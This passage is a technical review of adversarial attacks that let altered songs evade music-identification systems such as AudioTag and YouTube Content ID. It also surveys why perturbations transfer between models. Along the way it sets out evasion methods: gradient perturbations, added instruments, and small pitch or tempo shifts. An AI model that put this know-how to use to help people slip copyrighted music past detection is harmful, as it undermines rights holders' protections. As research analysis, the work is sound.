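The smoothing filter must also be much narrower than the Fourier kernels. If both were 1,024 samples wide at 8,000 samples a second, the filter would remove almost everything above 16 Hz, including nearly all of the music. Saadatpanah and colleagues use N in both formulas, but their network diagram gives the two layers separate widths, N₁ and N₂.

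Software libraries also define the kernel in different ways. According to DSPRelated, MATLAB's *hann* function includes the zeros at both ends, while *hanning* leaves them out. For an eight-point kernel, the first frequency removed would be about 2,286 Hz with *hann* and 1,778 Hz with *hanning*.

### How the filter changes the gradient

The filter also acts on the gradient as it travels back to the waveform. Call the filtered recording z. Each of its samples is

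z(m) = Σₙ h(n) · (x + δ)(m − n)

Sample j of the perturbation contributes to z(m) with the weight h(m − j). By the chain rule, the slope of the loss J with respect to that sample is

∂J/∂δ(j) = Σₘ h(m − j) · ∂J/∂z(m)

The backward pass through the smoothing layer is another sliding weighted sum, but with the kernel reversed. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the same rule in matrix form. If multiplying by a matrix C performs the convolution, multiplying by its transpose sends the gradient back, and the same kernel defines both matrices. Reversing a Hann kernel changes nothing because it is symmetric, so the same filter smooths both the waveform and the gradient that reaches it.

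In the example with N = 8, the gradient that reaches δ has no component at 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 Hz, whatever the later layers compute. This is because changing δ at those frequencies does not change z and so cannot lower the loss.

For frequencies that the filter weakens but doesn't remove, it reduces both the gradient and the effect of the resulting change to δ. At 1,000 Hz, it halves each of them. If each step is proportional to the gradient, one round therefore changes that part of z by a quarter of what it would without the filter. The figure is about 3% at 1,500 Hz and about 0.05% at 2,500 Hz, so the attack works mostly at low frequencies.

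In a speech recognition experiment, attackers adapted to a filter in a similar way. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a recogniser that discards frequencies outside a chosen band. The attacker had full access to the recogniser and set the gradient to zero outside the band. When the researchers narrowed the band from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–3,000 Hz, the attack put more of the perturbation inside it. The average signal-to-noise ratio of the successful attacks, computed over short segments, hardly changed (7.8 dB against 7.3 dB), but the number of successes fell from 18 out of 20 to 11.

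A wide filter may also hinder the attacker, because it weakens the song's high-frequency peaks inside the surrogate. With N = 8 at 8,000 samples a second, a peak at 2,500 Hz keeps about 2% of its strength. The attacker would have to change the recording about 45 times as much as without the filter to reach the margin c that the neighbourhood loss requires at that peak. The attack may therefore leave such peaks where they are, and a target that uses them could still identify the song, because a match needs only a small share of the hashes.

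### What reaches the target

The filter exists only inside the surrogate. The attacker submits the unsmoothed x + δ, so high frequencies in δ reach the target at full strength. The loss does not directly reward these frequencies, but no constraint excludes them. They can enter δ because the attack uses the Adam optimiser, whose steps are not proportional to the gradient, and clips samples that exceed the budget. If every step were proportional to the gradient and no sample reached the budget, δ would contain nothing at the frequencies the filter removes.

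In the first round, Adam's scaling comes down to taking the sign of the gradient, so every sample moves by the same amount. Suppose the gradient is a pure 1,000 Hz tone at 8,000 samples a second, timed so that no sample falls exactly on zero. Its signs are

+ + + + − − − −

and then repeat. This square pattern contains a 1,000 Hz tone and also a 3,000 Hz tone with 41% of its amplitude, although the filter had removed everything at 3,000 Hz from the gradient. Later rounds take running averages into account, but the scaling still differs from sample to sample and can add new frequencies. The gradient cannot remove the 3,000 Hz tone afterwards, because the surrogate does not register it.

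Clipping distorts the perturbation in a similar way by flattening the tops of its waves. *SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for images. Clipping each pixel to the valid range separately damages a smooth perturbation, so its method spreads the correction over neighbouring pixels.

Keeping some high frequencies can indirectly help the attack under the ℓ∞ budget. If every sample in the square pattern is at the cap, its 1,000 Hz component is about 21% stronger than the strongest pure tone with the same timing that the cap allows. The 3,000 Hz component has no effect on the surrogate, but it lowers the waveform's peaks, so the 1,000 Hz component can be stronger without exceeding the cap.

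These conclusions about the gradient, Adam and clipping are derived from the published formulas. Saadatpanah and colleagues do not present them as findings, and they do not report how much high-frequency energy their perturbations contained.

An attacker who wanted a smooth file could filter δ before adding it to the song. The result would still fit the budget, because a weighted average of numbers between −ε and ε lies in the same range. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, similarly filtered the perturbation to keep only 1,000 to 4,000 Hz before adding it to a recording played through a loudspeaker. Loudspeakers and microphones often cut frequencies outside the range of human hearing, so a perturbation that relied on those frequencies would have been lost.

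### Other methods called smoothing

Papers on adversarial attacks use "smoothing" for several different operations. Some act along the time axis, by averaging neighbouring samples or limiting the differences between them. Others act on the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the perturbation.

- Input smoothing, as in the surrogate's first layer, acts along time.
- The smoothed maximum, which gives the neighbourhood loss a usable slope, acts on the loss surface.
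- Averaging the loss over random noise also acts on the loss surface. The attacker adds different noise to several copies of x + δ and lowers their average loss, which favours perturbations that survive small changes to the recording.
- Filtering the gradient acts along time in audio. The surrogate computes the loss on the unfiltered recording, and the attacker smooths only the gradient before updating δ.
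- Forcing the perturbation to be smooth acts along time too, but it limits the file that the target receives.
- Randomised smoothing is a defence. The operator classifies many noisy copies of an upload and takes the most common label, which smooths the target's decisions.

Dabouei and colleagues penalize roughness in the perturbation with the term ‖δ − h∗δ‖², where h∗δ is the perturbation after a smoothing filter. This term is the energy of the part the filter removes. With the eight-sample Hann kernel from the table, it would include all the energy of a 3,000 Hz tone, a quarter of the energy of a 1,000 Hz tone and about 2% of the energy of a 500 Hz tone.

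Smooth perturbations can also arise without an explicit filter. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the compressed code from which a neural network generates an image, instead of changing the pixels directly. This favours broad, low-frequency changes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, describes another attack, Adversarial Weight Tuning, which adjusts the surrogate's parameters to make the loss surface flatter around the perturbation.

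Gradient filtering is also linked to the loss surface. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) wanted image perturbations that work on slightly shifted copies of a picture. Covering shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction would require computing 441 gradients in every round. They showed that filtering a single gradient gives approximately the same result if small shifts barely change the network's gradient. Their basic version takes the sign after filtering, which can put high frequencies back, just as Adam's first step does. Even so, Dabouei and colleagues observe that the finished perturbations were mostly low-frequency.

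## How well did the attack work against AudioTag and YouTube?

Saadatpanah and colleagues tried the attack on two services whose designs are secret. AudioTag is a free website that names the song in an uploaded clip. Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in users' videos. Both services recognised the original songs but missed altered versions. Listeners would not easily notice the alterations that fooled AudioTag, but the ones that fooled Content ID were plainly audible.

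### Attacking the surrogate itself

Saadatpanah and colleagues first attacked their own surrogate to see how small a perturbation could be if the attacker knew the system exactly. With the overlap loss, removing 90% of the surrogate's hashes required a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.012, for audio samples scaled from 0 to 1. Removing 95% required 0.023, and removing 99% required 0.038. They report that people could not notice these perturbations.

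The surrogate leaves out hashing and matching, so a "hash" here is presumably a single peak, and the experiment can't show which of the three percentages would be enough to hide a song.

### Attacking the two services

For the transfer attacks, Saadatpanah and colleagues computed both the default and the remix perturbations for 30-second fragments of pop songs. They also added random noise to the songs to test how much each service could tolerate.

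| Target | Perturbation | ℓ∞ norm | Reported ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 90% of hashes removed | white-box | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| AudioTag | default | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| AudioTag | remix | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| AudioTag | random noise | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| YouTube | default | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| YouTube | remix | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| YouTube | random noise | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Random noise needed four times the ℓ∞ norm of the default attack to evade AudioTag, a gap of about 12 dB, and about three times the norm to evade YouTube, a gap of about 10 dB. The attack therefore did more than mask the music with noise. AudioTag advertises that it can cope with noise, distortion and even changes of speed, and the noise test partly supports this claim.

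Compared with the white-box attack that removed 90% of the hashes, the default attack needed 2.5 times the ℓ∞ norm on AudioTag and about 8 times on YouTube. Some of that increase comes from the neighbourhood loss used in the transfer attacks, rather than from attacking an unknown system. This loss moves peaks further and would need a larger perturbation even against the surrogate.

The ℓ2 figures in the table are probably root-mean-square values, which divide the sum of squares by the number of samples before taking the root. They can't be ordinary ℓ2 norms because they are smaller than the ℓ∞ figures. An ordinary ℓ2 norm is never smaller than the ℓ∞ norm, since its sum includes the largest change. Uniform random noise with a cap of 0.32 has a root-mean-square value of 0.18, close to the 0.19 in the table.

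If that reading is right, the ℓ2 column is a better guide to loudness. The attack's advantage over random noise in that column is about 9 dB on both services, slightly less than in the ℓ∞ column. The white-box attack also looks much quieter in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞, because it reached its cap at relatively few samples. The default attack's root-mean-square value was about 5 times the white-box attack's on AudioTag and about 17 times on YouTube.

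The perturbation figures double when converted to a scale from −1 to 1. If a loud song has a root-mean-square level of 0.25 on that scale, the signal-to-noise ratio would be roughly 30 dB for the white-box attack, 16 dB for the default attack on AudioTag and 5 dB for the default attack on YouTube. The random noise that defeated YouTube would be stronger than the music, at about −4 dB. Saadatpanah and colleagues call the YouTube perturbations "quite noticeable" but add that people still recognise the songs immediately.

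They suspect that AudioTag's fingerprinting resembles their surrogate because the attack fooled AudioTag so easily. But AudioTag was also much less resistant to random noise, which doesn't depend on the surrogate. In their tests, YouTube tolerated about 2.7 times as much noise as AudioTag and about 3.3 times as much of the default perturbation. Most of the difference between the services could therefore come from AudioTag being less robust in general.

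### The preprint and the conference paper

The two published versions describe different tests. In the 2019 preprint, Saadatpanah and colleagues used two songs, "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" by Stevie Wonder and "Tik Tok" by Kesha. They could not share the altered files because of copyright law, so they ran the same attack on public-domain music and published those recordings instead.

The 2020 conference paper used top Billboard songs from the previous ten years and added success rates. The default attack fooled AudioTag on 90% of the songs and YouTube on 67%. The abstract's wording also became more cautious. The preprint simply reported that the adversarial music fooled industrial systems, while the conference abstract describes the perturbations as "audible but significantly smaller than a random baseline".

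The table of norms is identical in both versions, including the figures for random noise, but the preprint gives them as the sizes of particular perturbations that escaped detection, and the conference paper as the sizes needed to reach the two success rates. The attack's ℓ∞ figures could easily match, since Saadatpanah and colleagues reused their settings, including the ℓ∞ norm, for the larger set. It is less clear whether they measured the random-noise baseline again on that set.

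The paper also doesn't give the number of songs, which makes the success rates hard to interpret. A 67% success rate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 83% with 30 songs, and about 61% to 72% with 300.

### Missing comparisons

Random noise is a weak baseline. If every sample varies independently, the noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, while most of the energy in pop music is at low frequencies. Much of the noise then falls where the song has few strong peaks to disturb. A perturbation concentrated at low frequencies might do better, even if it were made without gradients. A stricter test would add the perturbation made for one song to a different song, which would keep the attack's typical loudness and frequencies without matching the perturbation to the second song's peaks.

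Saadatpanah and colleagues also did not test the attack without the smoothing layer or with a second surrogate. Their results therefore show that the whole method can transfer, but not how much the smoothing layer or the neighbourhood loss contributed.

### A rerun with listeners

In *Perception-Aware Attack*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) independently retested the attack against YouTube using the original source code. They were looking for alterations that sound better and doubted that norms accurately reflect what people hear. In a two-second excerpt of "Boom Boom Pow" altered by the original attack, the waveform had hardly changed, but one overtone had become much weaker and the pitch unsteady.

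Thirty-five students compared 60 pairs of original and altered clips, each five seconds long, and rated the difference from 0 to 5. A rating between 2 and 3 meant slight but noticeable noise, and one above 4 meant very noisy. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the ℓ2 norm, 0.09 with the ℓ∞ norm and 0.01 with the signal-to-noise ratio, where 1 would mean that the measure ranked the clips exactly as the listeners did. The clips included steady noise, short bursts and added notes, and this variety probably lowered the correlations, since more noise of a single type surely sounds worse. But these low correlations make it risky to compare different types of perturbation by their norms, as the 10 dB and 12 dB gaps do.

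Duan and colleagues then trained a model to predict the ratings from changes in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. Its predictions correlated with the ratings in this first study at 0.96. They were less accurate on new clips, where the mean squared error rose from 0.15 to 0.41 for returning listeners and 0.58 for new listeners.

Duan and colleagues' own attack adds quiet instrumental tracks that play the song's existing notes, for example a flute doubling the melody. The extra instruments create new peaks in the spectrogram while leaving the tune and rhythm mostly intact. Without following a gradient, the attack searches over the volume of each instrument for the mixture with the lowest predicted rating that still escapes a surrogate detector based on Wang's algorithm. To set that detector's thresholds, they uploaded test clips to YouTube and noted which ones YouTube caught, so their method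 is partly a query attack.

The main test used 240 clips of 30 seconds from each method, uploaded to a private YouTube channel. All the clips had escaped the surrogate detector, but YouTube still detected many of them. Larger perturbations raised both the success rate and the predicted rating, so a fair comparison uses ratings at the same success rate. The table includes a psychoacoustic attack, which starts from the original method and hides the perturbation close to louder sounds of similar frequency.

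| Attack on YouTube | Predicted rating at 20% success | Predicted rating at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 1.64 | 2.53 |
| Psychoacoustic | 2.30 | 3.60 |
| Saadatpanah and colleagues | 2.70 | nearly 4 |

Random noise had a predicted rating of almost 5 at 80% success. The rerun confirms that the original attack could still fool Content ID and that it sounded better than noise. It also confirms that the attack greatly reduced audio quality, since a rating near 4 is at the border between "noisy" and "very noisy".

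The original attack had a smaller advantage over random noise in listeners' ratings than in the perturbation norms. In a separate test, Duan and colleagues strengthened each perturbation until the clip just escaped YouTube, then asked 29 people to rate the clips, with higher scores being worse. For classical music, the original attack scored 3.15 with returning listeners and 2.91 with new ones. Random noise scored 3.40 and 3.12, about a quarter of a point worse. The added instruments scored 0.71 and 1.61.

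Adding an instrument was a reasonable way to evade detection even without optimisation. When Duan and colleagues chose one instrument and its volume at random, 31% of the clips with a predicted rating of 2.5 got past YouTube, compared with 20% for the original attack at a slightly worse rating. With 64 clips, that difference could be chance, and the original attack was ahead at high success rates. But at low distortion, the gradient gave no clear benefit over choosing an instrument at random.

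Duan and colleagues reported the problem to Google, which first classified it as an abuse risk. Google noted that copyright owners can ask YouTube to take material down, then decided not to track the issue as a security bug. There appears to be no later published test of these attacks on AudioTag or Content ID. Either service may have changed its fingerprinting since 2022, so the old success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work now.

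### Fingerprints trained on damaged recordings

Published fingerprinting methods have changed. Newer networks still learn from clean and damaged copies of the same music, as Google's Now Playing did, but researchers have worked on the kinds of damage. *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification* (Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues, 2025) made the damage more realistic by using background noise from 15 types of place, long echoes from real rooms and the measured responses of 25 microphones. The resulting network identified 85% of recordings from bars, nightclubs and concert halls when given ten seconds of audio, compared with 72% for the older network it was based on. With one second, the figures were 64% and 34%.

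As part of the training, Singh and colleagues stretched or shortened the recordings in time, shifted their pitch by up to five semitones, filtered them and passed them through a neural audio compressor. Their best network identified 96% of the compressed clips, while the Shazam-like program Dejavu identified 3%. But when a filter removed the high frequencies, the network identified 74% of the clips and Dejavu identified 87%.

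They report that Dejavu identified 91% of pitch-shifted clips, which is difficult to reconcile with other work. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that audfprint, which also matches peaks, identified only 7% after a shift of two semitones. In the same benchmark, the network that Araz and colleagues had trained identified every clip after a simulated re-recording through a loudspeaker and microphone, which closely resembles its training. It identified only 6% after the two-semitone shift, which its training did not cover.

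A network trained on ordinary damage may therefore fail on changes that were not in its training data, such as a perturbation computed against the network. Neither Araz and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues tested such perturbations, and Singh and colleagues leave alterations made to avoid detection for future work.

### How altered music reaches the services

Evading a matcher may not require a surrogate. Kazempourradi and colleagues searched for the smallest change in pitch or tempo that broke a match with open-source fingerprinting programs. For Chromaprint, the median was a quarter of a semitone for pitch and 5% for tempo. For audfprint, it was a quarter of a semitone and 2%, the smallest steps they tried. Most listeners would find these changes far less disturbing than the noise in the YouTube attack.

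Commercial systems may be harder to evade this way. When Duan and colleagues randomly changed the pitch of notes, 20% of the clips with a predicted rating of 2.5 got past YouTube. Random changes to the timing of notes got 16% of them past. These edits differ from speeding up a whole recording, so the comparison with the open-source programs is only rough.

In UMG Recordings' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2024), Universal's recording company and several others accuse the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore of supplying pirated songs to streaming and social media services. They allege that many of these are "sped up" versions of popular recordings, and that Believe knows such versions are more likely to get past the services' checks. Anyone with an audio editor can speed up a song. The uploaders also advertised the change, since six of the nine examples listed have "sped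 up" or "speed" in the title and the other three have "remix".

The complaint is weak evidence about Content ID in particular. Believe delivers music to the services in bulk through a direct feed, so its tracks may not go through the same checks as ordinary users' uploads. The companies also write that Content ID flagged cases where a recording claimed by Believe was the same as or similar to one of theirs. Music Business Worldwide reports that Believe rejects the accusations.

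Universal brought a similar case against another distributor, DistroKid, in September 2026. *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026) reports that Universal accuses DistroKid of distributing unauthorised sped-up and slowed-down versions of its recordings and lists 1,000 recordings in the exhibits. DistroKid asked the court on 4 December to dismiss the case and called the claim that its filtering is inadequate "flat-out wrong".

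Pex, which sells music identification, estimates that edited songs make up about 38% of the music on TikTok, according to Jambands. That figure doesn't measure evasion, because many listeners like sped-up versions and uploaders would have a reason to make them even if no service checked for copies.

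## Why do perturbations made for one model fool another?

Saadatpanah and colleagues computed their perturbations on a simple model of their own, yet many of the altered songs got past AudioTag and YouTube. Researchers have studied this transferability mainly with image classifiers, and the theories and experiments in this section come from that work, apart from a few tests on Android apps. They suggest what to look for in audio but don't show how well audio attacks transfer.

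### Early experiments

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow compared six kinds of model in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). Perturbed inputs transferred between models of the same kind, most strongly among those with usable gradients, such as neural networks. They also transferred between different kinds, though neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which copy the label of the most similar training examples) were the hardest to fool this way.

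Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested whether attacks transfer between large networks trained on ImageNet. They altered 100 photographs to fool one of five networks, then tested the altered versions on the other four. Untargeted attacks transferred easily, with the other networks misclassifying between 61% and 95% of the pictures. Targeted attacks rarely transferred, and no other network gave the chosen label to more than 4% of the pictures.

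To see why, they plotted the labels that each network gave to pictures on a plane through the original, with one network's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The region with the correct label had nearly the same boundary for all five networks, so a perturbation that left it for one network usually left it for the others. Further out, the networks disagreed about the label. No network's plane contained more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so an attacker could not produce most chosen labels by moving within it. Untargeted attacks, such as evading a copyright detector, therefore transfer more easily than targeted ones.

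Liu and colleagues improved targeted attacks by fooling several surrogates at once. The attacker solves

minimise −log(Σ αᵢ · pᵢ(x + δ)) over δ

where pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives the chosen label, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. With four surrogates, the fifth network gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the pictures, although the perturbations were about a third larger. They also submitted targeted pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. By their own judgement, Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the pictures made with one surrogate and 76% of those made with four. It gave labels close to the chosen one to only 2% and 18%.

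### The first-order formula

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over to the target. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss, both at the unaltered input. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best small perturbation against the surrogate points along its gradient:

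δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Multiplying each sample's change by the target's slope there and adding up the results gives

ΔL ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ, with cos θ = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ · ‖g‖)

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the gradients are the same, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖. To first order, no other perturbation of that size can do better.

Suppose a recording has only two samples, the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's is (1, 0). With ε = 0.1, the surrogate's perturbation is (0.1, 0), which raises the target's loss by 0.3. The white-box perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), which raises it by 0.5. The ratio of the two increases, 0.6, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

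For real models the cosine may be far lower. If it is 0.1, the attack has a tenth of the white-box effect and needs about ten times the ℓ2 budget to make up for it, which makes the perturbation 20 dB louder. That is still much better than random noise. A 30-second clip at 8,000 samples a second has 240,000 samples, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√240,000, or 0.002, with any given gradient, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Even when it raises the loss, noise would need about 49 times the budget of the surrogate's perturbation for the same effect.

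Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker shifts every audio sample by ε, following the sign of the surrogate's gradient ĝ. Each shift raises the target's loss where the two models' gradients have the same sign and lowers it where they differ. If the target's gradient is equally steep at every sample and the signs agree at 55% of them, the other 45% cancel most of the gain, leaving a tenth of the white-box effect. A surrogate can therefore be useful even if its gradient has the wrong sign at nearly half the samples.

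The formula explains why a transfer attack needs a larger perturbation than a white-box attack but a smaller one than random noise, though it doesn't predict the sizes well. On AudioTag and YouTube, random noise needed only three to four times the ℓ∞ norm of the default attack. Noise that loud can mask the spectrogram peaks, an effect the slope of the loss at the clean recording doesn't capture.

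### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that affect transfer. One is the target's sensitivity, ‖g‖, which is the size of its gradient. They trained pairs of classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Both classifiers in a pair used the same learning algorithm, but one had stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. The strongly regularised model had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. Gradient size is a less reliable guide to vulnerability when comparing different algorithms. A weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool.

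Gradient alignment is the cosine in the formula. Across pairs of surrogate and target, transfer attacks came closer to the white-box result when the cosine was higher. An attacker can't measure the cosine without the target's gradient, so it is more useful for explaining results than for choosing a surrogate to attack a closed system.

Gradient alignment and transfer could be correlated because similar models share some other property that makes attacks transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested the effect of alignment more directly by training eight pairs of small digit classifiers to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. This is strong evidence that alignment matters, at least for small networks on an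 easy task.

Variability describes how much the surrogate's loss depends on the particular data used to train it. Demontis and colleagues define it as the variance

V = E[L²] − (E[L])²

over surrogates trained on different samples from the same source. If V is high, the attack may settle on a perturbation that exploits a quirk of one training run. The formula for ΔL leaves this out because it takes the surrogate's gradient as given.

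In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, perturbations transferred better when the surrogate had lower variability. Strongly regularised surrogates usually did well, even with only a fifth of the training data, and the team recommends them for transfer attacks, although fooling them takes a larger perturbation. Saadatpanah and colleagues' surrogate has no variability in this sense, because a formula sets all its weights, but a perturbation could still be specific to its frame length and peak window.

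### Many directions can work

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examines how many different perturbations can fool a model. It proves that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the model's gradient, provided the input has that many dimensions. For a cosine of 0.1, the limit is 100 directions. Two surrogates can therefore have perpendicular gradients and both be useful against the same target.

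They used this result to construct perturbations for a small digit classifier. On average they found 44 perpendicular directions that fooled it, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, 15 directions fooled the first and about 2 of those also fooled the second. Mixtures still fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time.

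The same geometry suggests why several surrogates can be better than one. Suppose four surrogates have gradients of equal length, all perpendicular to one another, and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient. Their average has a cosine of 0.2, because the components along the target's gradient add up while the rest partly cancel. With k such surrogates the cosine is 0.1 · √k. Real gradients are unlikely to be arranged this neatly, but the calculation shows why it helps to use surrogates that differ from one another.

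*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method for choosing such a set for attacks on object detectors. The method compares the gradients of many candidate models and searches step by step for a group with low cosines between them. However, a surrogate that differs from the others still contributes nothing, to first order, if its gradient is also perpendicular to the target's.

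Tramèr and colleagues also measured how much larger a perturbation must be to fool a second model. Digits moved in the attack direction crossed the first network's decision boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The second network's boundary was 0.32 farther, or 0.63 if that network had been adversarially trained (trained on perturbed examples). Transfer therefore needed roughly 20% to 40% more perturbation, far less than the tenfold increase in the example with a cosine of 0.1. Digit classifiers are a particularly easy case, so this range probably shouldn't be applied to commercial systems.

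### Where the linear approximation fails

The first-order formula is accurate for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the model's loss is nearly linear. Liu and colleagues found that the gradient changed sharply as they moved away from the original image. Even when they moved in the direction that should have made the network more confident of the correct label, the network began to misclassify the image sooner than when they moved in a random direction. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so the cosine at the starting point describes only the first step.

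They also found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, even though untargeted attacks transferred well. One possible explanation is that gradients can have a cosine close to zero and still be similar enough for attacks to transfer. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.0026 in size. A cosine of 0.03 would look like zero in a table but be more than ten times that size. The perturbations were also large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the positions of nearby decision boundaries may have mattered more than the gradients at the original image.

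A rise in the loss doesn't guarantee an error, since the right label may still have the highest score. One of Liu and colleagues' plots shows a small region of wrong answers close to the original image for one network but not for the others. An attack that stopped in that region would have fooled that network with a tiny perturbation, but none of the others. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible, instead of stopping at the first error.

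Some targets have no useful gradient. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each applying a series of yes-or-no tests. Its output doesn't change under a small enough perturbation, so the formula predicts no effect. Yet Demontis and colleagues fooled forests with perturbations made on other models. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The yes-or-no tests in a peak-based fingerprint matcher don't protect it from transfer attacks either.

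The forests resisted the attack better when it could change only a few features. In a test on Android malware, the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features to an app, and most of the trees didn't test any of the features that changed. A perturbation that changes every sample of a recording is more like the attack on digits.

### Features, architecture and training data

Gradient alignment does not explain why two separately trained models would have similar gradients. One explanation is that they learn the same fragile features, patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Other explanations focus on similar architectures or training data. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of transfer. The experiments behind five of them included no defended targets, and many used large perturbations.

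Tramèr and colleagues tested how much shared features matter by altering a dataset. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of perturbations transferred between them. They then changed two pixels in the centre of every picture so that their values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A quadratic model can tell the digits apart by the sign of the two pixels' product, which a linear model can't compute.

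After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations no longer transferred in either direction. Two accurate models for the same task can therefore both be vulnerable without sharing a weakness. This may also be why the perturbations that fooled the neural network CLAP didn't fool Chromaprint, which uses hand-designed features.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated the effects of architecture and data in a much larger experiment. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ordinary photographs or on face recognition) and five training sets. They then altered 2,000 fake pictures to fool each detector, changing no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255, and tested the altered pictures on the other 59.

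They used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and CW-EOT, which lowers the average loss over slightly rotated, shifted, resized and noisy copies of a picture and aims for a margin of confidence. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector they were computed on. Against the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded only 7.21% of the time on average, and CW-EOT 19.52%. These rates exclude fakes that the target missed even before the attack.

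The averages hide large differences between pairs of detectors. The table shows the increase in transfer, in percentage points, when the surrogate and target shared one property, with the other relevant properties held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad design family | 3.7 | 7.1 |

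All eight effects were statistically significant, so no single explanation is enough. Their order of importance also depends on the attack. Sharing the exact design mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity, but they did not measure the detectors' gradients. The attacks differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference changed the order.

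The strong effect of pretraining suggests that fine-tuning leaves some of the original network's weaknesses intact. An attacker who knows or guesses which public network a company started from may therefore have a useful surrogate without knowing anything about the company's data. This could matter in audio too, where many systems reuse the same pretrained encoders.

Mamede and colleagues also calculated how often at least one perturbation from a collection of surrogates would fool the target. They excluded surrogates with the target's exact design and those trained on all the kinds of fake that the target had learned from. The average success rate was still 64.48%. This figure counts a success if any of 60 to 80 altered versions of a picture works, so an attacker would need luck or feedback to match it. Submitting every version would amount to a query attack. The result does show that an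 operator who tests a system with one surrogate and sees the attack fail has learned little about the system's security.

The study is limited because each detector was trained only once, so chance differences between training runs could affect the results for individual pairs. Many detectors were also unreliable on kinds of fake they had not seen in training, and none had a defence against adversarial attacks.

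### Robust models as surrogates

Awad and colleagues found that adversarial training, which makes a model harder to attack, also makes it a better surrogate. They used four small network designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, and trained each design both normally and adversarially. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered pictures, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

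| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The robust surrogates did better against both kinds of target, and the difference was much larger against robust targets. The two columns are harder to compare because the table includes pictures that the target would have got wrong anyway, and the adversarially trained networks in the collection classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered pictures correctly.

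Awad and colleagues attribute the result to the image features each network uses. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and background. Many models use the shape of the animal, so a perturbation that disrupts that shape should fool more of them. The evidence is a few example pictures. If the explanation is right, perturbations can transfer through robust shared features as well as fragile ones.

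*PubDef* (2023) examined 264 perturbed versions of each of three small images, made with various source models. The versions made with adversarially trained models showed some signs of lying in a low-dimensional space, which offers some support for the idea that such models share a limited set of weak directions.

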